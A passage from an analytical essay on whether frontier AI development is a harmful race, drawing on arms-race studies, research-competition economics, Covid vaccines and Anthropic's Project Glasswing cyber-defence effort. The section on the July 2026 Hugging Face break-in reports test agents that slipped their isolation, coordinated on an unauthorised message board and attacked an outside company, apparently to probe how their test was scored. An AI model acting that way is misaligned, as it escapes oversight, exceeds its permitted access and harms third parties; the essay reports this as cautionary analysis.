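Critics objected that Wallace counted every pair of opponents separately, so the two world wars appeared in his data many times. Paul Diehl's *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) merged such disputes and measured military build-ups differently. It found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that most of the wars in its data had no such build-up before them.

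In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared the rival measures to try to resolve the disagreement. She found that mutual build-ups made escalation to war more likely, but mainly before 1945. Nuclear weapons are one plausible reason for the change, since they make war between great powers far more destructive.

These studies have a selection problem because they include only disputes that have already broken out. Suppose arms races deter most disputes. Of 100 pairs of rivals that are racing, only 10 have a dispute, and 8 of these disputes become wars. Of 100 pairs that are not racing, 60 have a dispute, and 12 of these become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find that 80% escalate to war after a race and 20% without one, even though the racing pairs fought fewer wars.

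In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) studied pairs of long-standing rivals, whether or not the two were in a dispute. They looked for periods when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years. Rivals that raced were more likely to get into disputes and to go to war. This counts against the idea that arms races mostly deter conflict, but it does not rule out that states arm because they already expect to fight, in which case the race would be a result of the danger as well as a cause.

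For AI, these studies are most useful as a warning about method. A count of accidents at companies that raced would have the same problem, because companies may hurry most when a technology is already close to a dangerous threshold.

### What carries over to companies

Companies compete under a government that can inspect them, fine them and set a common rule, but the British and German governments had no such authority above them. This is the most important difference, and it favours restraint because a company that fears being overtaken can ask for a law that binds its rivals. Nixon could only sign a treaty and hope the Soviet Union would keep it. The advantage does not extend to foreign rivals.

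AI companies also know more about each other than the Soviet Union and the United States did. Their staff move between them, they buy chips from the same few suppliers, and they release products that anyone can test. A mistake as large as the missile gap would be less likely to last four years, although unreleased models can still surprise competitors. The same contacts spread discoveries quickly, as spies did for the Soviet bomb, so one company's progress helps the others more directly than one navy's new ship helped another. Investors who own shares in several of the companies also gain less from one side winning than a government would.

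Companies, however, sell what they build. A battleship costs money every year, which is why Richardson included a term for expense. An AI model can earn money that pays for the next one, so cost slows companies less than it slows states. Customers would also pay for better systems even if there were only one company, which means a large *g* in Richardson's equations. This makes it more plausible that rivals would continue after one company left. Selling to customers also gives companies a reason to react when another joins, because the newcomer can take their customers.

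### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous whether or not it is one. If leaders believe that a rival is racing, they have a reason to keep secrets, cut short debate about safety and treat cooperation as naive. Their rival sees this and does the same, so a false belief in a race can start a real one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to challenge this language and present AI as something countries could develop together for shared benefit.

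The missile gap and Ovchinnikov's success in getting money by pointing to what the Americans might do both fit their argument well. AI companies have similar incentives. A company that describes its rivals as close behind gives investors a reason to provide more money and regulators a reason to leave it alone. One that exaggerates its own progress to attract customers may push its rivals to speed up, as Khrushchev's exaggerations about Soviet missiles pushed the Americans to build more of their own.

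A critic could reply that AI companies would compete for customers and staff even if nobody used the word "race". Avoiding the word would not remove the incentive to compete, and it might hide a problem that needs a common rule. People who want to slow AI down also have to explain why the companies cannot easily do so alone. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that some of the competition was real, so they would disagree with this critic mostly about how much the language matters.

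History suggests that alarm about a rival affects the size and speed of an arms race more than whether one happens. Germany was building a fleet before the naval scare of 1909, and the Soviets had a missile programme before anyone spoke of a missile gap. In both cases, the alarm led to a larger and more hurried response than the evidence justified. According to the Arms Control Association, the American defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the intelligence figures would for the first time show what the Soviets would probably build instead of what they could build. Companies that justify their speed by pointing to their rivals seldom make that distinction.

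## What studies of research competition between firms show

When a company justifies its speed by pointing to its rivals, it is making a claim that economists have tested in other industries. Researchers can use records of what firms spent, patented and released to check whether a close rival made a firm work faster, and what the firm gave up for speed.

### Whether rivals speed up research

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, tested whether drug firms race each other, using internal data on individual research programmes at ten major firms. A patent can give the first firm to find a drug many years of sales without competition, so firms have a reason to race. If they were racing, each should have spent more when its rivals did. After allowing for events that affected them all, Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak correlation between the firms' spending. They also found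 that a firm's research was more productive when its rivals were getting good results. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success would leave less to find, so they concluded that the firms were learning from each other.

The result on spending supports the third premise of the inevitability argument, that a company's presence does not make its rivals work appreciably faster. The result on learning counts against that premise, because a company whose findings make its rivals more productive speeds them up even if their budgets stay the same.

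Cockburn and Henderson cautioned that their results did not rule out strategic behaviour. Firms that are always afraid of being overtaken might spend heavily all the time, and their budgets would then change little in response to any one rival. Four drug companies helped pay for the study, and the industry had an interest in a finding that it did not waste money on races.

Rivalry was easier to see among makers of computer disk drives. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the technological leader innovated more than the leader did. He adjusted for differences in technological opportunity and access to money, and for firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and where there were many entrants. Firms in those situations may have less reason to respond to particular rivals,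 so the difference suggests that rivalry was part of the cause. But followers may also have had an easier task, since they could copy some of what the leader had done.

If AI companies behave like disk-drive makers, several companies will work harder to catch whichever one takes the lead, but the leader may still stay ahead for some time. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests a model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, finds that leaders tended to stay ahead in mature generations of the product. *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) reviews research finding that firms also innovate more persistently in fields where each advance builds on the last and people learn by doing. AI research has both features. A company that gives up its lead may therefore find it hard to regain, which helps explain why companies are reluctant to slow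 down alone.

### The inverted U

Competition gives firms a reason to innovate, but it also reduces the profits that pay for innovation. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared these effects using British firms' US patents. They treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, so a graph of the relationship looks like an upside-down U.

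An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a firm with a clear lead earns 10 and the firm behind it earns nothing. If competition is mild, two level firms earn 6 each, so either would gain 4 by pulling ahead. If competition is fierce, they earn only 1 each, so either would gain 9 by pulling ahead. But a firm that is behind would then gain only 1 by catching up, instead of 6.

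In Aghion, Bloom and colleagues' model, competition spurs firms that are level with their rivals to innovate and discourages firms that are behind. As competition gets fiercer, level firms break away from each other sooner, so more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower, and innovation eventually falls. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues also found, as the model predicts, that gaps between leaders and followers were wider where competition was stronger, and that the curve relating competition to innovation was steeper in industries whose firms were closer together technologically.

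Later researchers have questioned how general the curve is. In *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, Juan Correa (2012) reanalysed the same British data and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s but had no clear relation to it afterwards. He linked the change to the opening of a new American court for patent appeals in 1982. In *The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. He suggested that the results may differ because British firms had been closer together technologically than American ones.

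Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon came closer to measuring what difference a single company makes in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011). They estimated a model of the market for computer processors and then removed AMD, Intel's main rival. In the model, processors improved 4.2% faster without AMD, although customers paid much more for them. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to make better ones to persuade existing owners to upgrade. AI companies mostly charge for continuing use, so they depend less on upgrades and this result probably doesn't apply to them.

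The findings of these studies vary too much to estimate how much competition affects AI research. The theory of Aghion, Bloom and colleagues is still useful, because laboratory experiments also show that the effect of competition depends on the size of the gap between rivals. Competition is therefore more likely to spur the closely matched American AI companies than their Chinese rivals, which are further behind.

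### Faster and worse work on popular proteins

The best evidence that researchers cut corners to win comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In the main method, a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require the team to deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and scores every structure for quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein in the archive.

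To estimate how attractive each project had looked before anyone finished it, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite the result in its first three years. They based the predictions on thousands of characteristics that scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions were rough, accounting for about 18% of the variation in actual citations. To measure quality, they combined three standard scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data was, how well the model fitted data that the project's team had set aside for checking, and how many parts of the model had physically implausible angles.

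Hill and Stein then compared projects at the 90th percentile of appeal with projects at the 10th. In ordinary university and industry laboratories, about 6% of the less appealing projects were in a race, meaning that a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's version became public. The share was nearly four percentage points higher among the more appealing projects. Scientists finished these projects about two and a half months, or 11%, sooner, but the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

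Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, in case appealing proteins are harder to work on. The quality gap shrank by only a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist. The gap there was about 0.5 standard deviations, so careless scientists choosing appealing proteins cannot explain most of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in this comparison.

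The most informative comparison was with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams assigned to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had much less interest in publishing first. Only 19% of their structures led to a journal article, compared with 83% of those from other laboratories. If structures of appealing proteins were lower in quality only because those proteins were harder to work on, the structural-genomics groups should have shown the same pattern.

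| More appealing projects compared with less appealing ones | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 2.5 months less | 2 months more | About 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | About 0.4 |

Structural-genomics groups and ordinary laboratories did work of similar quality on the least appealing proteins, but the structural-genomics groups did better on the most appealing ones. They were also faster at every level of appeal, by more than a year on average, probably in part because they seldom wrote an article. But they spent more time on appealing proteins than on unappealing ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein attribute the differences in the last column to competition. This assumes that any hidden difficulty increases with appeal by the same amount for both kinds of team,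 which they could not check directly. Their measure of time also starts when a team collects its X-ray data, so it leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

Hill and Stein also tested the explanation with a survey that asked structural biologists to imagine having promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others that probably nobody was. Among the 309 who replied, those with a rival planned to spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for the others. They planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks than the others, counting each "maybe" as half a check. The difference may be small because people are unwilling to admit that they would be careless, or because they underestimate how much haste harms their work. The survey also covered thousands of scientists in other fields, and in every field those with a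 rival planned to finish sooner.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), by the same economists, found that teams that lost one of these races were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they received less attention than the winners. Researchers rushed even though the losers usually got some reward, and the commercial stakes in AI are far larger. According to a review of Hill and Stein's work in Jotwell, legal scholars similarly worry that rewarding the first person to file a patent may encourage inventors to refine their inventions less.

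Although the first teams received the credit for speed, other scientists later redid many of their poor structures. The best later versions closed about three quarters of the quality gap. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and most improvements required a new experiment. Using a cost of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that other teams spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on repairs, depending on which repeated structures are counted.

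Structural biologists once had an informal rule against such races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left the protein to that team. The rule worked without government enforcement in a small community where cheating was easy to notice, but it broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. Frontier AI also has few competitors, but their unreleased work is harder to see, and breaking a similar rule would be far more profitable.

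### Why firms crowd into quick projects

Competition can also change which problems firms try to solve. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) studied drug companies' choices during the first half of 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic suddenly made one field much more valuable. It compared vaccines with other treatments. Most experts expected vaccines to be slower to develop but more useful.

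Their explanation starts from the fact that one success makes the next less valuable. In their example, a vaccine alone is worth 10 and a drug alone is worth 6, but whichever comes second is worth half as much. Finding the vaccine first therefore gives a total of 13, while finding the drug first gives 11. The example also assumes that the drug is twice as quick to find, that firms are patient, and that each firm receives the full value of whatever it invents.

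With two firms, each expects a payoff of 6.5 if both work on the vaccine and then on the drug. A firm that starts with the drug instead expects about 6.2, so neither switches. With four firms, each expects 3.25 if all start with the vaccine, but a firm that switches to the drug expects 3.35. Switching gives up some of the total value but improves that firm's chance of winning something before its rivals do. Each firm therefore has a reason to switch, even though all four would be better off if they all stuck to the vaccine.

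The data fit this account fairly well. Vaccines made up 46% of new Covid-19 projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and 19% afterwards. Vaccine projects continued to start at about the same rate, but many more firms entered the field to work on other treatments, often existing drugs. Inexperience does not fully explain the change, because the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% to 51%, among firms that had worked on both vaccines and infectious diseases before.

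Bryan and colleagues estimated that if a planner had allocated the research for the greatest social benefit, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. They attribute only a small part of that gap (10.2%) to racing. Most of it arose because drug companies could not expect to earn close to the full value of a vaccine to society. The estimates depend heavily on assumptions about each project's chance of success, which Bryan and colleagues took from the history of other infectious diseases, and about the expected rewards, which they inferred from firms' choices. Some firms may also have chosen quick treatments because patients needed something immediately.

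Safety research might suffer in the same way. Learning how an AI model reaches its decisions could take years, while training it to avoid an embarrassing answer may take days. If the quick fix satisfies customers, it reduces the commercial reward for the slower work. A careful new company could unintentionally make this worse. Bryan and colleagues note that even a non-profit organisation that enters to work on the most valuable project may push profit-seeking firms towards quicker ones. The net effect of a company joining the race to do slow safety research therefore depends on both the work it does and any such work its rivals drop.

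### Doing research in order to use other people's

The strongest support in economics for staying active in a field in case of need comes from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989) and *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they argued that firms do research partly so that they can use what others discover. A published result is of little use to a firm that has nobody who understands it. Absorptive capacity is their term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially.

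In their model, a firm's useful knowledge is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*).

*M* is the knowledge a firm gets from its own research, *R* is the knowledge from its rivals' research, *θ* is the share of *R* that leaks out, and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science. The firm can use only a fraction *γ* of this outside knowledge. That fraction is its absorptive capacity, and it rises as the firm does more research of its own.

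Suppose 100 units of outside knowledge are available, and a firm that does no research can use none of them. If the firm produces 20 units itself, it can use 50 of the outside units. Producing another 20 might let it use only 10 more. These numbers are invented, but returns that diminish in this way would favour keeping a competent research team over leading the field.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their prediction that firms spend more on research where outside knowledge is harder to learn, using spending data from 1,719 American manufacturing business units and a survey of research managers. As predicted, spending generally rose more with the importance of basic science than with that of applied science, whose results are usually easier to use. The evidence is indirect, because managers' opinions are an imprecise measure and firms in industries close to basic science may spend more because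 there is more to discover.

The history of drug research also shows that published knowledge does not spread by itself. According to Cockburn and Henderson, in the 1960s and 1970s publicly funded discoveries typically took many years to affect private drug research, and many firms made only limited use of them. The companies that later adopted a more scientific approach encouraged their researchers to publish and work with outside scientists.

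Cohen and Levinthal warned that firms which stop investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because they no longer recognise which new developments matter. A government or charity that hired its first AI researchers when an emergency began would have the same problem. This supports an important premise of the emergency argument, that nobody could acquire the necessary expertise quickly enough once a crisis had started.

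But absorptive capacity is the ability to learn from others, so a firm can have it without being ahead of them. The leading firm has the least to learn from its rivals. A permanent outside team that trains somewhat weaker models and can study the best ones could therefore have much of the preparedness that companies cite to justify frontier research.

Being near the frontier would not always be enough to help in an emergency. In the equation, *θ* is small if companies keep their methods secret, so even a highly skilled outside team has little to absorb. The emergency might involve one particular model, which the people who trained it would know best. A team six months behind may also lack experience with a new kind of system. These are good reasons to give rescuers access to frontier companies' models, records and staff. They justify building another frontier company only if the existing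 ones would refuse that access or could not be trusted to provide it.

Absorptive capacity also weakens the inevitability argument, because the companies best able to use a newcomer's discoveries are the other leading developers.

### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI has few leading companies, and each watches the others closely. This makes it more like the processor market than like science, where hundreds of teams may be working in secret. Lerner found that many entrants weaken the pattern, which suggests that AI companies respond to each other more than firms in a crowded industry would. Having few competitors also makes a common rule easier to negotiate.

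Imitation is faster in AI than in drug development. A patent stops rivals from selling the same drug for years, whereas AI companies often match each other's new abilities within months. Fast imitation reduces the reward for each advance, which could discourage research. But it also keeps the companies technologically close, and in the theory of Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, competition spurs close rivals most. AI models can also help with AI research, so an advance may speed up a company's research before the company sells anything. Disk drives and protein structures were far less useful to their makers in this way.

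AI differs most from these other fields in who bears the harm. A drug company that hurries still has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell its drug. A poor protein structure wastes other scientists' time and money, but they can replace it a few years later. A dangerous AI system might do lasting harm to people outside the industry before anyone could correct the mistake. None of these studies measured such harm. They measured patents, product improvements, research projects and the quality of structures. Their evidence that competition can make researchers hurry and cut corners is therefore more useful for AI than their estimates of the damage from haste.

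## What frontier research contributed in real emergencies

The emergency argument depends on comparing the help a company could give in a crisis with the harm of rushing. A few recent crises show how useful such help has been and how soon others could have provided it.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists can design one as soon as they have the virus's genetic sequence. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks stopped it from provoking a damaging immune reaction. BioNTech, founded in Germany in 2008, and Moderna, founded in the United States in 2010, then spent about a decade learning to manufacture mRNA and get it into cells. Neither company had a product on the market when the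 Covid-19 pandemic began.

The sequence of the new coronavirus became public on about 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine design two days later. BioNTech partnered with Pfizer, which had no comparable record in mRNA but could run a trial of more than 40,000 people and manufacture the vaccine on a huge scale.

| Vaccine | Type | First dose in a trial | First authorisation based on a large trial |
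|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | April 2020 | 2 December 2020 (UK) |
| Sinopharm | Inactivated virus | April 2020 | 9 December 2020 (United Arab Emirates) |
| Moderna | mRNA | March 2020 | 18 December 2020 (US) |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Viral vector | April 2020 | 30 December 2020 (UK) |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | July 2020 | 27 February 2021 (US) |
| Novavax | Protein | May 2020 | November 2021 (Indonesia) |

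Other types of vaccine arrived between one week and eleven months after the first mRNA vaccine. Russia and China had started vaccinating some people earlier, before they had results from large trials.

Estimates of the lives saved by Covid-19 vaccines vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson and colleagues, 2022) estimated that they prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million if the model also allows for deaths that countries did not report as Covid-19. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) assumed that infection was less deadly and put the total at about 2.5 million up to 2024. These figures cover every type of vaccine. Airfinity, a health data company, credited the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine with saving slightly more lives in the first year than Pfizer–BioNTech's.

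The counterfactual effect of mRNA research is smaller, because the other vaccines would still have arrived. Spread evenly over the year, 14.4 million prevented deaths come to 1.2 million a month. If the whole world had started vaccinating four weeks later, around a million more people might have died on that estimate, and far fewer on the lower one. The loss could have been larger, because the other manufacturers were already struggling to make enough doses. The mRNA vaccines also prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in their main trials, compared with about 70% for Oxford's.

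Experience at the frontier did not guarantee success. CureVac had worked on mRNA since 2000, longer than either of its better-known rivals, but its first Covid-19 vaccine was only about 48% effective.

This kind of emergency had also been foreseen. In 2018 the World Health Organization listed two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, among its research priorities, along with "Disease X", its name for a threat nobody had yet identified. NIH scientists and their collaborators had learned from MERS how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Moderna, BioNTech and several makers of other vaccine types used that result, and Oxford adapted a vaccine it had been developing against MERS. BioNTech is the better example of unplanned help, since it had worked mainly on cancer.

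Research on mRNA vaccines had endangered almost nobody before 2020, so even a modest chance that it would help in a pandemic justified it. It did not start the COVID-19 pandemic, though scientists still disagree about whether other virus research did. Frontier AI research needs a stronger justification because it adds to the same danger that it helps people prepare for.

### DeepMind's predictions of viral proteins

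Early in the pandemic, the AI company DeepMind also tried to help by publishing the predicted shapes of six little-studied coronavirus proteins on 5 March 2020. It had produced them with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its genetic sequence, and it warned that nobody had yet checked them by experiment.

DeepMind's protein structure predictions came too late for the most urgent work and did not cover the proteins it required. Vaccine designers needed the structure of the spike protein, which a team at the University of Texas had already published in February. The antiviral drug Paxlovid blocks a different protein, the main protease, whose structure Chinese scientists had also released by then. Academic groups also published computer predictions, so DeepMind's help was replaceable.

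In 2021 one group of researchers combined DeepMind's prediction for a protein called Nsp2 with electron microscope images to build a more complete structure than the images alone allowed. Laboratory work also confirmed that another of DeepMind's predictions was accurate. This was useful science, but neither the main vaccines nor Paxlovid depended on it. DeepMind unveiled a much more accurate version of AlphaFold in November 2020, after the first vaccine trials had succeeded.

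### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing comes closest to what the emergency argument describes, because a frontier AI company used its newest model to help others defend against a danger it thought was imminent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company's unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let an attacker crash a system, take control of it or steal data. The model had found one that was 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had found another in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the problem.

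Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to developers who would release them carelessly. It had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing its own model. It therefore delayed a general release, and the revenue it would have brought, so that defenders could search for flaws first.

Eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access at the start, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, many in power, water and healthcare. In August it made the model's successor available through a security product and set up a $35 million fund for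 open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

The danger was already visible two months before the announcement, when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Project Glasswing was an attempt to reduce a danger that Anthropic's own frontier research had helped cause. Programmers had made the flaws long before, but models like Mythos Preview make them much easier to find and exploit. Amodei has cited Mythos Preview as evidence that AI now poses real risks to cybersecurity and that governments need binding rules.

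### What the numbers of flaws and fixes cover

In an update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Anthropic based the total largely on what partners told it, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

Anthropic separately scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined the results in November. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted only 217 of the 37,966 findings as marked fixed. But Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 629 fixes on the same date.

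| Number | Software covered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Partners' own | Serious flaws found by 22 May |
| 271 | Mozilla's Firefox browser | Flaws fixed in one release, of any severity |
| 37,966 | Open-source projects that Anthropic scanned | Suspected flaws by 2 November, most of them unchecked |
| 5,087 | The same projects | Flaws reported to maintainers |
| 629 | The same projects | Fixes on Anthropic's dashboard |
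| 217 | The same projects | Fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger |

The 217 fixes cannot be the whole project's total, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in a single release. Partners that repair their own code do not need to use Anthropic's reporting system. Dividing 217 by 37,966 is also misleading, because 37,966 includes every suspected flaw, and Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of them. By the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them.

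Timing may explain part of the gap between the ledger's 217 fixes and the dashboard's 629. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company keeps a finding's details secret until its disclosure window closes, so the ledger could lag behind the dashboard. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421, and he suspected careless record-keeping. Between then and November the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208, so his conclusion that repairs have stalled depends on which record is right.

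Even the higher number is low. In May, Anthropic pointed out that developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and that many reports were still recent. That explanation has since weakened. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, according to dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still have been open in November, apart from any that Anthropic later removed as duplicates.

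Anthropic attributes the small number of fixes mainly to a shortage of people. By October it had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws and reviewed only about 6,000, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Maintainers were overloaded too, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company then began offering maintainers a tool to request scans and check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts much of the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

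The quality of the reports affects how much time they take to handle. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers tend to be stricter. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 34 reports from Anthropic and decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low-severity, and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck. In September, Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

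VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the worst flaws in time, so the low number is not conclusive. Repairs carry a risk too, because attackers can study them to learn how to break into systems that have not installed them. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, said a repair gives attackers "a complete blueprint".

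### Why Mozilla fixed so many

Mozilla's results are the best public evidence that Mythos Preview helped. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement to both better models and better methods, so the new model was not necessarily twelve times as good. Between the two searches, Mozilla's engineers built a system that directs a model to one file after another, makes it prove each suspected flaw with a working test, and removes duplicates. They built it using Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. Monthly security fixes had already risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then jumped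 to 423 in April.

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla also owned the software, so it could drop other work. Anthropic's business customers had the same advantage with their own code. By Anthropic's count, they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in that code using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, in the three weeks after the company launched a scanning tool for them. That is over three times the number of open-source fixes on the dashboard in November.

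An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mozilla found with the model. But few people have that skill, and the model's advantage was that it could search a very large program cheaply.

Older precautions also mattered. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole class of attacks, and its engineers later saw Mythos Preview try those attacks repeatedly and fail. Such work doesn't require a frontier model, and it protects against attackers whose abilities nobody has yet measured.

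### How soon rivals could do the same

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs two simulated cyberattacks in which a model must complete a long series of steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This suggests that Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was short, though one simulation does not prove that the models were equally good at finding flaws.

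Models that anyone can download were further behind. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter gap also applied to Mythos Preview, open models would have matched it between August and November 2026.

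That may be too early, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, on known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) had judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of a model OpenAI released in December 2025. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

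These gaps make Anthropic's capability fairly easy to replace. Its most distinctive contribution was probably giving defenders access first, since a rival could have released an equally capable model to everyone at once.

Defenders used that head start unevenly. By 22 May, when GPT-5.5 already existed, maintainers of open-source software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Mozilla had released its 271 fixes in April. A few weeks' warning therefore helped organisations with staff ready to act much more than it helped volunteers.

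### The break-in at Hugging Face

Frontier research directly caused an emergency in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

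Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Having built the agents did not help the company recognise them quickly. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might escape a test, so this type of accident was foreseeable, though the target was not.

Once OpenAI knew, it could contain the agents and give investigators the records of what they had done. No outsider could do either, because the agents were OpenAI's own. But nobody would have needed this help if OpenAI had not run the test, so it does not support the emergency argument. OpenAI later paused some of its training, which may have reduced the risk of a repetition but did not help the systems already breached.

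METR and Redwood Research both published findings on the attack, though neither builds frontier models. They needed access to OpenAI's records and people who knew how to interpret them. The employee-like access that Amodei wants for outside evaluators could give them those records.

A frontier model might help the victim of such an attack read through logs and analyse malicious code. But such requests can look like requests for help with hacking, so safeguards may block them. Anthropic acknowledged in its April announcement that its planned safeguards would affect some legitimate security work, and later set up a programme for professionals to apply for fewer restrictions. A victim not already approved may get more help from a weaker open model run on its own computers. Kimi K3, for example, did not refuse to help with hacking tasks in the British and American tests. Open models also help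 attackers, so the best remedy is probably to approve emergency responders before they need access.

OpenAI could argue that the incident gave the world an early warning, and that similar agents would eventually have attacked someone where the damage would have been worse. That may be true, but an outside company was harmed by a test it had not agreed to.

### When second place is enough

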